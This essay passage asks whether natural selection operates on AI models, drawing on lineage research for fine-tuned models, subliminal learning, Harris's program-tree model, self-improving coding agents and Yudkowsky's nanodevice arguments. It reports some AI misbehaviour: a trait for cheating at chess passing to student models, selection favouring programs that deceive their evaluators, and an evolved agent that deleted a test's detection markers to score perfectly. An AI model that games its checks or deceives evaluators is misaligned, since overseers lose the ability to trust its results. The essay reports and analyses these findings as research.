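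Distilled students also scored close to zero, at 0.002, so a family tree based on weights would leave them out.

A controlled population gives a better idea of how much siblings vary. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (Falk, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) describes ten image-recognition models trained from scratch and 24 fine-tunes of each. The average fine-tune was about an eighth as far from its parent as the ten originals were from each other. But the distance depended heavily on the training algorithm. The weights moved about 140 times as far with AdamW, a common one, as with SGD, another, so a developer's technical choices can largely determine how much variation a family has.

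Falk and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the trees with an existing method. When the descendants were successive snapshots from one training run, the method scored 82 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed and false links. It scored below 10 per cent when the descendants were siblings that differed in random seed, learning rate or algorithm. It is much easier to tell which family a model belongs to than to work out the order of descent within the family.

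A model's behaviour also reveals some of its ancestry. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to the texts it trained on, and models fine-tuned from it keep part of that increase. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, used this to reconstruct 25 small trees without examining weights. When they had the training texts, they identified the right parent 74 per cent of the time, against 13 to 17 per cent by chance. The signal is weaker with less information. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) used single-token outputs to place models in their documented families and was right 59.5 per cent of the time, against 18.4 per cent by chance.

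A child model can also lose knowledge that its parent had. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this to test claims of parentage in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*. They check whether the knowledge the child kept and the knowledge it lost add up to what the parent had.

These results show strong heredity but don't support the premise of low variation. A base model, which only continues text, behaves very differently from its chat version, yet Llama 2 and its chat version scored 0.995 out of 1. Small differences in weights can cause large differences in behaviour, just as small differences between the hypothetical solar-powered machines could cause large differences in reproduction.

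### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distilled models can also inherit traits by subliminal learning, as when a student picks up its teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In their number experiments, they discarded the 23 to 38 per cent of the teacher's answers that broke the required format and trained each student on 10,000 of the rest. A preference for owls passed to students that started from the same base model as the teacher. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Three of that paper's four researchers also worked on the original study.

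Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain the condition, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any training text, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how sensitive each output is to each weight. A student that starts from the same base and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference will change its weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

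Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is a square and so is never negative. Whatever the text is about, the step cannot take the student away from the teacher's change, and it will usually take the student towards it. A student with a different base has different sensitivities and different outputs to begin with, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Some transfer does occur between different bases, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Tang and colleagues separated the effects of two things that copies of a model share, their starting weights and the order of their original training data. In the Pythia family of research models, 47 per cent of students that shared only starting weights with their teacher outperformed every control student, and the median gain among those that did was 6 percentage points. When they shared only the data order, 16 per cent outperformed every control, and the median gain was 1.9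 points. Starting weights had no such advantage in a second family, OLMo, where the researchers varied the choice of training data instead of its order.

The frequencies of the numbers alone can carry much of the signal. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

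The training method matters as much as the base model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time when all its weights were trained, and 87 per cent of the time when it was trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. This supports the claim in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that full training suppresses the transfer of the preference at this scale. But Feng and colleagues also strengthened the transfer by penalising large changes in weights and by adding more lists. They concluded that it is caused by constraint on the student in general, of which LoRA is one form.

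Skills and behaviours can pass this way, as well as a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, compared with the teacher's 95.2 per cent. Another student, trained on number lists, learned to reply in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts containing a woman's name from the teacher's training set, and to none containing a man's. A third, whose teacher cheated at computer chess, tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model.

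Not every trait can be transmitted. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not pass on. Adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity also failed to induce those preferences directly.

Cumulative selection requires a trait to survive more than one such step. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran three chains of ten generations. Each chain began with a teacher fine-tuned to prefer owls, and they made every later generation by training a fresh copy of the base model on its predecessor's number lists. When asked questions about choosing an animal, the teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6 per cent of answers, the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent, and the base model in none.

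After the first step, the loss averages about 10 per cent per generation. This figure may understate the typical loss, because the researchers chose two of the three starting teachers for producing a lot of usable data. Eight teachers that differed only in random seed all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. The strength of the trait in a teacher therefore did not predict how much usable data it could supply to the next generation.

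The trait also depended on context. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift in the teachers' direction. A behavioural test run without that prompt would therefore have missed the shift.

Other traits behave similarly. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained each model in a series on its predecessor's outputs, and most traits faded or stayed the same. Traits grew reliably only when the researchers kept training one model to prefer its own outputs, and the growth disappeared when they restarted from the base model each time.

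The owl preference is the closest real counterpart to Yudkowsky's prion, a defect that one robot arm builds into the next even though the instructions are perfect. A filter that accepts only digits misses the preference, just as a check of the instructions would miss the prion, because neither defect changes what is being checked. But the preference weakens as it is passed on, while the prion is copied in full, so the preference would spread only if developers chose models that have it as teachers often enough to make up for the loss.

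### Who leaves descendants

Reproduction among models on Hugging Face is extremely uneven. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between fine-tunes and their parents, and about 120 million pairs of siblings. Each pair contains two siblings, so the average fine-tune has 2 × 120 million ÷ 191,072, or roughly 1,250 siblings. If developers had chosen parents at random from all 1.86 million models, the average would have been about 0.1. The actual distribution is as concentrated as it would be if about 150 models had each produced an equal share of the fine-tunes.

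If every model counts as a possible parent, the standard deviation of relative fitness is about 110, compared with 0.158 in the first population of solar-powered machines. By Price's equation, the most that selection can shift a trait's average is proportional to this figure. A correlation of 0.01 between a trait and the number of fine-tunes would therefore shift the average by more than one standard deviation of that trait in a generation.

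Uneven reproduction is selection only if inherited traits help cause it, and Laufer and colleagues did not test whether a model's traits predict how many descendants it has. They report that fine-tunes are much more likely than quantised copies or adapters to have descendants, but that difference is only partly heritable, because a fine-tune's children may be quantised copies. They also found that models with a DOI, a permanent reference number like those given to journal articles, get 29 times as many downloads as those without. However, downloads don't measure how many descendants a model has, and developers may be more likely to request a DOI for a model that is already popular.

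Their counts allow a rough test of whether the tendency to have many descendants is inherited. If it were, the children of prolific models would be prolific too. Among fine-tunes that have a grandparent in the data, the parent had on average about 490 siblings, far fewer than the 1,250 of the average fine-tune. Fine-tunes from the biggest families therefore tend to have fewer children than other fine-tunes, perhaps partly because developers prefer to start from the famous original. A fine-tune inherits most of the original's abilities but not its publisher's reputation, and developers can still choose its parent instead.

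Model families also lose popularity. The ten largest grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A trait associated with high fitness during a family's rapid growth might have had no such advantage a year later.

### How far these families meet the conditions of 2007

Fine-tuned families have plenty of the variation that Yudkowsky expected nanodevices to lack. They vary considerably in behaviour and enormously in how much they reproduce. Turnover is harder to judge. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million models in July 2026, so at least a third of them had arrived since Laufer and colleagues collected their data. But the new models add to the older ones without replacing them, and few are ever used to make further models. The models do replicate, though people copy them and choose which ones to copy.

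Fine-tuned models inherit their weights faithfully enough that the weights still identify a model's family after long retraining. They inherit the traits that distinguish one relative from another less faithfully. At a loss of 10 to 15 per cent per generation, selection could still change the mix of traits over a few generations. To build anything over hundreds of generations, selection would have to restore each trait as fast as transmission lost it.

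Only 21 per cent of the fine-tunes in the Hugging Face data have a documented grandparent, and only 6 per cent have a great-grandparent. Even the deepest family trees, at nearly 40 generations, are far short of the thousand or so that Yudkowsky allowed for each part of a complex adaptation.

The condition with the least support is a lasting correlation between characteristics and reproduction. The data are fully compatible with such a correlation, but they don't show that any inherited trait has kept its advantage from one generation of models to the next.

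## Whether fast deliberate design replaces selection

Fine-tuned models differ from their parents mostly because a developer wanted them to. Yudkowsky's premise about speed applies to these deliberate changes. If designers improve machines much faster than selection can, any complex features the machines have will be the designers' work. But selection might still determine which designs become common, so it matters both how slow selection is and whether fast design stops it.

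### Where the 6 per cent and the 768 generations come from

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky considers a mutation that gives its carriers 3 per cent more offspring than everyone else, a large advantage for a mutation. The mutation has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading to the whole population, which would take about 768 generations in a population of 100,000.

The chance is so low because most new mutations disappear by bad luck while they are still rare. In a population of constant size, the first carrier leaves 1.03 offspring on average. If the actual number follows the usual random pattern (a Poisson distribution), the carrier has a 36 per cent chance of leaving none. Write s for the advantage, here 0.03, and π for the probability that a line founded by one carrier never dies out. The line dies out only if the lines of all the carrier's offspring do, which gives

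1 − π = e^(−(1+s)π)

When s and π are small, the right-hand side is approximately 1 − (1 + s)π + π²/2. Cancelling the shared terms gives π ≈ 2s, or 6 per cent. A commenter under *Seq Rerun Evolutions Are Stupid But Work Anyways* supplies a fuller formula, which gives 5.8 per cent. The approximation works only for small positive advantages in large populations. Another commenter under the original post pointed out that the chance is higher in a growing population, so a new type among freely multiplying nanodevices would have a better than 6 per cent chance.

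The time comes from compound growth. In each generation the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s, which is close to e^s. The mutation starts with one carrier in a population of N and has to continue until roughly one non-carrier is left. The ratio therefore has to rise from 1/N to N, a factor of N², and the number of generations t satisfies e^(st) = N². Hence

t = 2 ln(N)/s

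With N = 100,000 and s = 0.03, this gives 768. Population size makes little difference, since a population of 500,000 needs only 875.

A mutation can take longer to appear than to spread. Yudkowsky notes that in a population of a million, with one copying error per 100 million bases, a particular mutation appears about once in a hundred generations. Since only 6 per cent of these mutations succeed, a successful one takes about 1,700 generations on average to appear, and another 921 to spread.

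Features with interdependent parts take even longer to evolve. Suppose gene B gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. While one animal in a hundred has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common, which is why Yudkowsky allows about a thousand generations for each part. In the comments he accepted that the parts could overlap somewhat, because B would be under significant selection once half the population had A. By the same compound-growth argument, A reaches half the population in half the total time, or 384 generations.

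These figures are in generations, which differ enormously in length. For humans, 768 generations take about 19,000 years. For a device that copied itself every 1,000 seconds, they would take nine days if new devices kept replacing old ones at that rate. One commenter argued similarly that blind trial and error on computers may be worthwhile if each trial uses few enough resources. Yudkowsky replied that genetic algorithms, programs that imitate natural selection, could tune a shape to meet dozens of criteria or find a fast algorithm about 37 lines long, but were hopeless at designing anything larger. Besides running quick trials, human programmers can make a part in anticipation of another that doesn't exist yet, change several parts at once, and learn from a single failed test.

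### Corporations, stars and business plans

Selection and design might work together in companies, which compete for limited resources, go bankrupt and sometimes produce spin-offs. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky places companies between stars, which don't inherit longevity from one another, and organisms. A company's character depends largely on its key officers, and its chief executive cannot be duplicated when it splits. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection can accumulate for only about four generations before the earlier ones fade. Even with perfect copying, he thought, corporations would be at most ten generations into their equivalent of the RNA world, an early stage of life before DNA.

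Yudkowsky then compared the contributions of design and selection in bits. One bit is enough information to halve the number of possibilities. If half of all companies fail, selection has supplied one bit, and if only one in 32 survives, it has supplied five. A complex feature of a company takes hundreds of bits to specify. He argued that people supply these through designed changes worth perhaps a thousand bits each, and that bankruptcy adds a few more. In living things, the changes are random and selection supplies thousands of bits.

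This is a good argument about where complicated features come from, but it doesn't measure how much selection affects the final result. Suppose eight entrepreneurs each write a thousand-bit business plan, and competition eliminates all but one. Selection has supplied only three bits. But if the surviving plan was cheapest because it dumped waste in a river, those three bits explain why the whole industry now dumps waste. People designed every detail of the plan, including the dumping, but they didn't collectively choose it over the other seven.

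A commenter on the 2007 post objected that Yudkowsky had picked the wrong unit of selection. In *The Origin of Wealth*, a 2006 book on the economy as an evolving system, Eric Beinhocker argues that selection acts on business plans (broadly, ways of doing business) rather than on corporations. A plan can spread when a rival adopts it, without any company reproducing. The commenter believed that such plans met all seven of Yudkowsky's conditions. Another commenter doubted that they met the condition of high-fidelity inheritance, because human concepts are fuzzy and differ from one mind to another.

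That reply is convincing for ideas that people pick up by watching a competitor, but weaker for anything written down. As a third commenter pointed out, companies also pass on documents and computer programs, often in vast quantities, and these can be copied exactly. But people who receive a plan usually revise it on purpose, however well it was copied. A business plan may therefore change too quickly for selection to build a complex feature in it, although competition still determines which plans survive.

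### Metzger on designed descendants

Metzger expected future entities to design their descendants but saw no reason why this would end selection. In his view, design changes where variation comes from, and competition for limited resources still determines which variants persist.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that engineers make every family of machines 20 per cent more efficient each year. One family starts with 1 per cent of the population and grows by 10 per cent a year relative to the others, because its licence lets anybody copy it. After 50 years, the machines are about 9,100 times as efficient, entirely because of design, and the freely licensed family has grown to 54 per cent of the population. The engineers' speed did not slow its spread, because they improved every family equally.

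They could have stopped it by giving every family the same licence. If they had done so after five years, the favoured family would have levelled off at 1.6 per cent. So designers can end selection by removing the differences in reproduction, but only if they notice those differences and are able to change them. In a market, rivals may copy a successful feature for their own reasons. Yudkowsky noted that investors and imitators can spread a profitable idea quickly, whereas a gene has to spread through its carriers' offspring.

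Metzger's point doesn't refute the claim that complex features will come from design. In this example, selection only changed which family's machines were most common. It didn't make the machines more efficient or produce new machinery. Whether selection among designed machines can do more depends on what each design leads to later.

### Harris's tree of programs

Harris built his April 2026 model to study that question. In the usual models of biological evolution, mutations are small and roughly reversible, so a population can return to where it started. Self-designing AIs can choose from so many programs that a lineage is very unlikely to reach the same one twice. A terabyte of memory can hold any of about 10^(2.4 trillion) different programs. Harris therefore arranges programs in an infinite tree that branches from a single starting program, and lineages only move away from that program.

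In each generation, humans first allot computing power to each program's descendants (its fitness, f). The program's code then determines the probability, Q, that it will propose each possible successor. If a program has a fitness of 2 and proposes successor X with probability 3/4 and successor Y with probability 1/4, one unit of that program leaves 1.5 units of X and 0.5 units of Y. Applying both steps to every program gives the next generation, and dividing each program's amount by the total gives its share. Humans control only f, because they can refuse to run a successor but cannot choose what a program will propose.

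A program's immediate fitness is a poor predictor of its long-term success in such a tree. For example, program A might have a fitness of 3 but descendants that all have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but descendants that all have a fitness of 2. If each starts with one unit, A's line has 3 units after the first generation and stays there. B's line has 1 unit, then 2, then 4, so it overtakes A's in the third generation and keeps doubling.

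Harris measures this long-run success by what he calls the lineage exponent. He takes the total size of a program's line after s generations, finds its s-th root, and lets s grow without limit. The result is the average factor by which the line multiplies per generation, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. If a line fluctuates too much for this limit to exist, Harris uses upper and lower values. A child's exponent cannot exceed its parent's, because all the child's descendants are also the parent's. Any branch whose exponent falls below that of the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, however large it was at first.

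Selection can raise fitness substantially in this model even when the designers do no better than chance. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1. Each program is equally likely to propose a better successor or a worse one, and the size of the change halves each generation, starting at 0.5. Without selection, the average fitness would stay at 1. But the better branches get more computing power, and their descendants eventually dominate. The population's long-run growth factor converges on 2, the highest fitness that any line can approach.

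Selection requires variants that exist at the same time. If each program proposes only one successor, and that successor is worse, there is only one kind of program at any given time. Fitness then keeps falling, and humans can only refuse to run the successor. The lone self-improving AI that Yudkowsky described in 1998 is in this situation. He was right that it would not be evolving in the biological sense, but this also means that selection won't correct a bad redesign.

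### How locked copies help selection

Harris looked for conditions that would rule out such a decline. Under the weaker of the two he studied, every program has a fixed minimum chance of proposing a successor at least as fit as itself. If that minimum is 10 per cent and the highest reachable fitness is 2, the long-run growth factor cannot fall below 0.2. This bound is very low, and average fitness may still rise and fall forever.

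The stronger condition, locking, guarantees that fitness converges on its highest reachable value if fitness has an upper bound. It requires every program to have at least some fixed minimum chance of making a locked copy, which has the same fitness as its original and produces only more locked copies.

The proof compares growth rates. Suppose again that the chance is 10 per cent and the limit is 2, and take a level just below the limit, such as 1.9. Some reachable program has a fitness above that level, say 1.95, and its locked copies multiply by 1.95 in every generation. Everything outside the locked lines with fitness above 1.9 grows more slowly. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. Unlocked programs with a higher fitness send at least a tenth of their offspring into locked lines above the level, so the part that stays outside multiplies by at most 0.9 × 2, or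 1.8. The locked lines therefore gain on everything else by at least 2.6 per cent per generation, or about 13-fold in a hundred generations. The same reasoning works for any level between 1.8 and 2, however close to 2, so the average has to approach 2.

Exact copying therefore helps selection here by protecting the best designs from the next redesign, whereas in Yudkowsky's argument it hinders selection by depriving it of new variants. Eventually nearly the whole population consists of locked copies, although a small unlocked remainder may keep producing improvements.

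The bound on fitness is essential. Without it, a new program can produce so many offspring that they far outnumber all the locked copies made before it, even though most of those offspring are useless. Useless programs can therefore repeatedly make up a large part of the population, even as average fitness rises without limit.

Selection in the model favours traits that bring a program more computing power, whether or not people want those traits. Harris considers an AI that gains fitness both from capability and from deceiving the people who evaluate it. He assumes that the two contributions add up and evolve independently. With locking and bounded fitness, both converge on their maximum. For example, if capability can contribute up to 8 and deception up to 2, only a program with the most of both can reach the highest total of 10. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead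 of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, though programs might still find ways to score well without doing the task.

The result depends heavily on the two assumptions. For example, if deceiving evaluators took effort away from useful work, no program could maximize both, and the fittest one might deceive very little. Harris acknowledges other limits. His AIs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to what humans and other AIs do, and they cannot change how they design successors in response to the state of the population. His tree also rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of earlier ones. People routinely merge open models, so his theorems don't apply directly to those model families.

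### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some engineers now use selection as a design method. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents. The name refers to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

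The system starts with one simple agent, made up of a language model and the Python code that gives it instructions and tools. The model's weights never change. In each round, the system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be chosen, but every agent in the archive has some chance. The parent reads its own test records, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The child then attempts ten coding tasks, and takes larger tests if it does well. It joins the archive if it works and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

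After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score on SWE-bench, a test that uses problems from real software projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. In a second experiment, the score on the full Polyglot test, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agent had scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search. Some drop on the full test is expected, because picking the highest of many noisy scores partly rewards luck. The improvements were still mostly real. When Zhang and colleagues tried a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 per cent in the agent evolved on SWE-bench and 19 per cent in the original agent.

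The individual changes were ones a programmer might make. Agents learned to replace a specific piece of text instead of rewriting a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. In Yudkowsky's terms, these are designed mutations that arrive complete. Choosing the best of 81 agents at the end supplies only about 6.3 bits of information, though the earlier choices of parents add more. Even if every agent had descended from the one before, there would have been only 80 generations, far fewer than the thousand Yudkowsky gives for a single part.

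Selection still made a difference. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version with no archive, in which the latest working agent always modified itself, and it did worse on both tests. A bad change in that version handicapped every later agent. With the archive, the system could return to an earlier agent or keep working on a promising one that had temporarily fallen behind. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two children that scored below their parents. In another comparison, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon levelled off. The full system therefore benefited both from inheriting better designers and from choosing among several lineages. Its archive works much like Harris's locked copies, because it preserves old agents exactly while their descendants change.

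Later systems have improved both the selection and the design. Wang et al. (2026) found that an agent's own score poorly predicted how well its descendants would perform. Their *Huxley-Gödel Machine* therefore chooses parents by the combined performance of their descendants, a practical measure related to the lineage exponent. It beat earlier self-improving systems and used less computing time. One of its agents matched the best officially checked results of human-engineered agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the test.

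In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed how agents decide what to modify. Earlier systems usually showed an agent one failed attempt at one task. Liu and colleagues also let an agent compare its attempts at different tasks, which helps distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. The agent can also study how an agent from another lineage handled the same task, work out what it did better and write its own version of the improvement. With a Qwen model whose weights stayed fixed, the Polyglot score rose from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. The same evolved code scored 96.9 per cent with a DeepSeek model.

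Biological species can hardly share adaptations between lineages. As Yudkowsky observed, a new venom in snakes does nothing for foxes. By contrast, *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, a system that picks two parents in each round and pools their code changes and test records before deciding what to try next. Such exchanges speed up design, but they also make lineages more alike, which may leave less variation for selection to act on. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a more extreme case, Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. An agent that only changes itself in place produces no variants for selection to act on.

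### When learning makes lineages alike

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate how much selection and design each contribute to adaptation when all lineages are heading for the same goal. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. A population grows fastest in the long run if the proportion choosing each action equals the probability that it will succeed. One action's probability of success suddenly rises from 40 to 60 per cent. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and the rest still behave in the old way.

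Lo and Zhao simulated how long the population would take to recover 99 per cent of the growth it was losing.

| Kind of evolution | How the old behaviour improves | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | It doesn't, and the better-adapted lineage has to replace it | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Each generation learns a tenth of what remains and passes it on | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | Each generation also tries a change that removes up to half of the remaining error | 6.2 |
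| Agent-directed, ten variants | Each generation tries ten such changes and keeps the best | 3.9 |

The Darwinian population is slow mainly because the adapted lineage is so rare at the start. It gains about 8 per cent per generation on the others, and at that rate it needs roughly 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. The rarer it is, the longer this takes, whereas the learning populations don't have to wait for a rare lineage to spread. If nobody has the right behaviour at the start, selection alone never produces it.

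This ranking comes partly from the model's assumptions. Lo and Zhao assume that all learning and every attempted change move behaviour in the right direction, and their Darwinian population has no mutation. Even so, with these numbers, learning has a higher long-run rate of improvement than selection only if it removes more than 7.8 per cent of the remaining error per generation. The calculation shows what follows if designers can reliably find improvements, but it doesn't test whether they can.

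Search has limits too. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents working in parallel had taken about 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. In their model, if one attempt might remove almost all the remaining error, 10,000 attempts per generation add about ten times as much speed as one. If no attempt can remove more than half of it, they add at most 2.3 times as much. This kind of design also involves a form of selection, since the agent makes several variants and keeps the best.

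Selection between the two lineages fades as the population learns, because the adapted lineage spreads only by growing faster and loses that advantage as the other catches up. Yudkowsky suggested something similar in 1998 for superintelligences that all found the same best strategy. But the effect requires every lineage to learn the right thing.

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that rewards the wrong behaviour. The agents then approach the wrong target just as quickly, and trying more variants gets them there sooner. In an example they cite from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the goal was to stop an agent from falsely reporting that it had used its tools. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false reports. The scoring was automatic, which bears out Harris's warning that objective tests do not prevent this kind of cheating.

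In the model, selection eventually corrects the mistake, because the adapted lineage still has the right behaviour and the others have stopped approaching it. The correction can take a long time. If the evaluator's target is 50 per cent when the best value is 60, the agents come close to the target in about six generations. The adapted lineage then grows only about 2 per cent faster than they do, and it needs some 450 generations to make up half the population. It spreads only because reproduction in this model depends on real success, not on the evaluator's score. If the score also determined which agents were copied, selection would favour the mistake.

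## Selection among exact copies, and how many generations it needs

A population may not have 450 generations to correct a mistake. Yudkowsky argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that self-copying machines would use up their raw material within a few generations and would rarely die and free some up.

### How soon the matter runs out

Yudkowsky did not work out the number, but it is easy to estimate. A bacterium weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kg, and a self-copying nanodevice might weigh about the same. The Earth's mass is 6 × 10²⁴ kg, enough for 6 × 10³⁹ such devices. Since log₂(6 × 10³⁹) is about 132, a population starting from one device would use up the planet after about 132 doublings. At 1,000 seconds per doubling, as in the prion example, this would take about 37 hours. The visible universe contains roughly 10⁵³ kg of ordinary matter, and turning all of it into devices would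 take only 226 doublings.

Yudkowsky counts generations by turnover, adding up the fraction of the population that is newly made at each moment, which gives even fewer generations than doublings. If all the devices copy themselves at the same time, half the population is new after each doubling, so 132 doublings amount to 66 generations. This is also the average number of copying steps between a device and the founder. Yudkowsky allows about a thousand generations for each part of a complex adaptation, so a goo that consumed the Earth this way would stop long before evolving one new part.

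Even a shift among existing types takes time. Suppose that copying is perfect, and that one type leaves 10 per cent more offspring per generation than its rival but starts as one device in a million. To match its rival, it has to gain a factor of a million, so the number of generations t satisfies 1.1ᵗ = 10⁶. Hence

t = ln(10⁶)/ln(1.1) ≈ 145

In a population that keeps replacing its members, the favoured type continues to spread, and after another 145 generations only one member in a million is of the rival type.

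The goo would use up the planet before the favoured type could catch up with the others. If one device in a million is of the favoured type, at least a million devices already exist, which leaves about 112 doublings before the material is gone. If the favoured type multiplies by 2.2 each time the others double, it gains on them by a factor of 1.1¹¹², or about 43,000. It then makes up 4 per cent of the goo when the material runs out, and its share stays there if devices are not replaced. To draw level in time, it would have needed an advantage of just over 13 per cent per doubling instead of 10.

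| Extra descendants per doubling | Gain on rivals in 132 doublings | Gain on rivals in 226 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's prion (less than a millionth of 1%) | Less than one part in a million | Less than two parts in a million |
| 1% | 3.7-fold | 9.5-fold |
| 3% | 49-fold | 800-fold |
| 10% | 290,000-fold | 2.3 billion-fold |

A shortage of matter therefore prevents small advantages from having much effect, even if they are perfectly heritable. It does little against large ones.

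### After the Earth is gone

Yudkowsky thought the goo would then hardly change. Diamond is more stable than protein, so the devices would need to rebuild parts of the goo only when an asteroid hit. He estimated that less than one generation might pass between the end of the Earth and the death of the Sun.

The estimate is reasonable if asteroids are the only cause of death. The Sun has about five billion years left, so to complete one generation in that time, the goo would have to rebuild an average of one five-billionth of itself each year. That is about 10¹⁵ kg, roughly the mass of an asteroid 10 km across. Asteroids of that size hit the Earth about once in 100 million years, so each would have to destroy around a hundred million times its own mass of goo to bring about even one generation.

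But Yudkowsky also assumed that the devices would leave one another alone. In his message of January 2004, Metzger expected death to stay frequent, especially when "less prepared entities meet more prepared ones". Any device is raw material for another that can take it apart. If two builders released different designs and one could dismantle the other, the designs would keep competing after the rest of the planet had been consumed. With exact copying, though, this might add only about one generation, in which the stronger design replaced the weaker. Many rounds of replacement would require new designs to keep appearing.

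Software could avoid the shortage of matter. One commenter under the 2007 post worried more about evolution in the programs that nanobots exchange than in their hardware. A program that spreads from one device to another overwrites its predecessor in the same memory, so it can go through any number of generations without using more matter, whereas the machines are limited to 132 doublings.

### Microbes, foxes and beans

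Many single-celled species have no appreciable limit on their life span and still evolve, which shows that a population can evolve without ageing. Metzger concluded that selection doesn't need frequent death either. But microbes that don't age can still starve or be eaten, and in a population of constant size one cell must disappear for every cell that division adds. Microbes have very high turnover, so they don't show that selection can continue without it.

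A long time also doesn't guarantee much evolution. Hanson once argued that aliens a million or a billion years ahead of humans would be adapted mostly to their latest environment, because they would have had so long to adapt. In Cato Unbound's *Evolution Won't Go Away* (2014), the anthropologist Jerome Barkow replied that evolutionary change comes from differential reproduction and can therefore be rapid or extremely slow. Goo that stayed the same for five billion years would be an extreme case of slow evolution.

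Metzger's best evidence was about the number of generations. He wrote that people had produced astounding changes in animals in six to twelve generations, and mentioned mid-twentieth-century Russian domestication experiments. He almost certainly meant the silver foxes that the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding for tameness in Siberia in 1959. Belyaev's team usually let no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females breed. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in 1999 that the tamest class, pups that sought out human contact and licked people as dogs do, made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation and 35 per cent of the twentieth.

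The foxes support Metzger's claim that a few generations can be enough, but they were not really wild, because they came from fur farms where people had bred foxes for decades. Kathryn Lord and colleagues argued in 2020 that some of the famous changes, such as spotted coats, were present in farmed foxes before the experiment began. Belyaev's team was selecting very harshly from existing variation. Males in the chosen 5 per cent had a far larger advantage over the other 95 per cent than the 3 per cent advantage in Yudkowsky's calculation.

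The same treatment would do nothing to a population of exact copies. In 1903 the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen came close to testing this with self-fertilising beans, where all the descendants of one plant are nearly identical genetically. Choosing the heaviest beans from a mixed crop raised the average weight of the next crop, but choosing the heaviest from a single plant's descendants did not, because their extra weight came only from differences in growing conditions.

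### One lost limit

The most serious objection in the comments on the 2007 post is the case of a nanobot whose offspring lack the circuit for switching off replication. The commenter was probably Nick Bostrom, because other comments from the same account refer to his papers as the commenter's own.

A mutant of this kind has the largest possible advantage, because its rivals have stopped reproducing. Suppose a trillion devices have reached their limit and switched replication off, and one has lost the circuit that does this. If the mutant line doubles every 1,000 seconds, it needs 40 doublings to match the other trillion, which takes about 11 hours. Selection has then raised the mutants from a single device to about half the population without producing any new mechanism.

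The example requires much stricter error correction. Engineers can prevent complex adaptations just by keeping heritable mistakes too rare to build on one another, but to prevent runaway copying they have to stop every instance of one particular mistake. If they make a trillion devices and want at most one chance in a thousand that any of them lacks a working limit, the chance for each device must be below 10⁻¹⁵. A hash check can make the chance of an undetected error in the stored instructions much lower than that, but the circuit itself could also be faulty.

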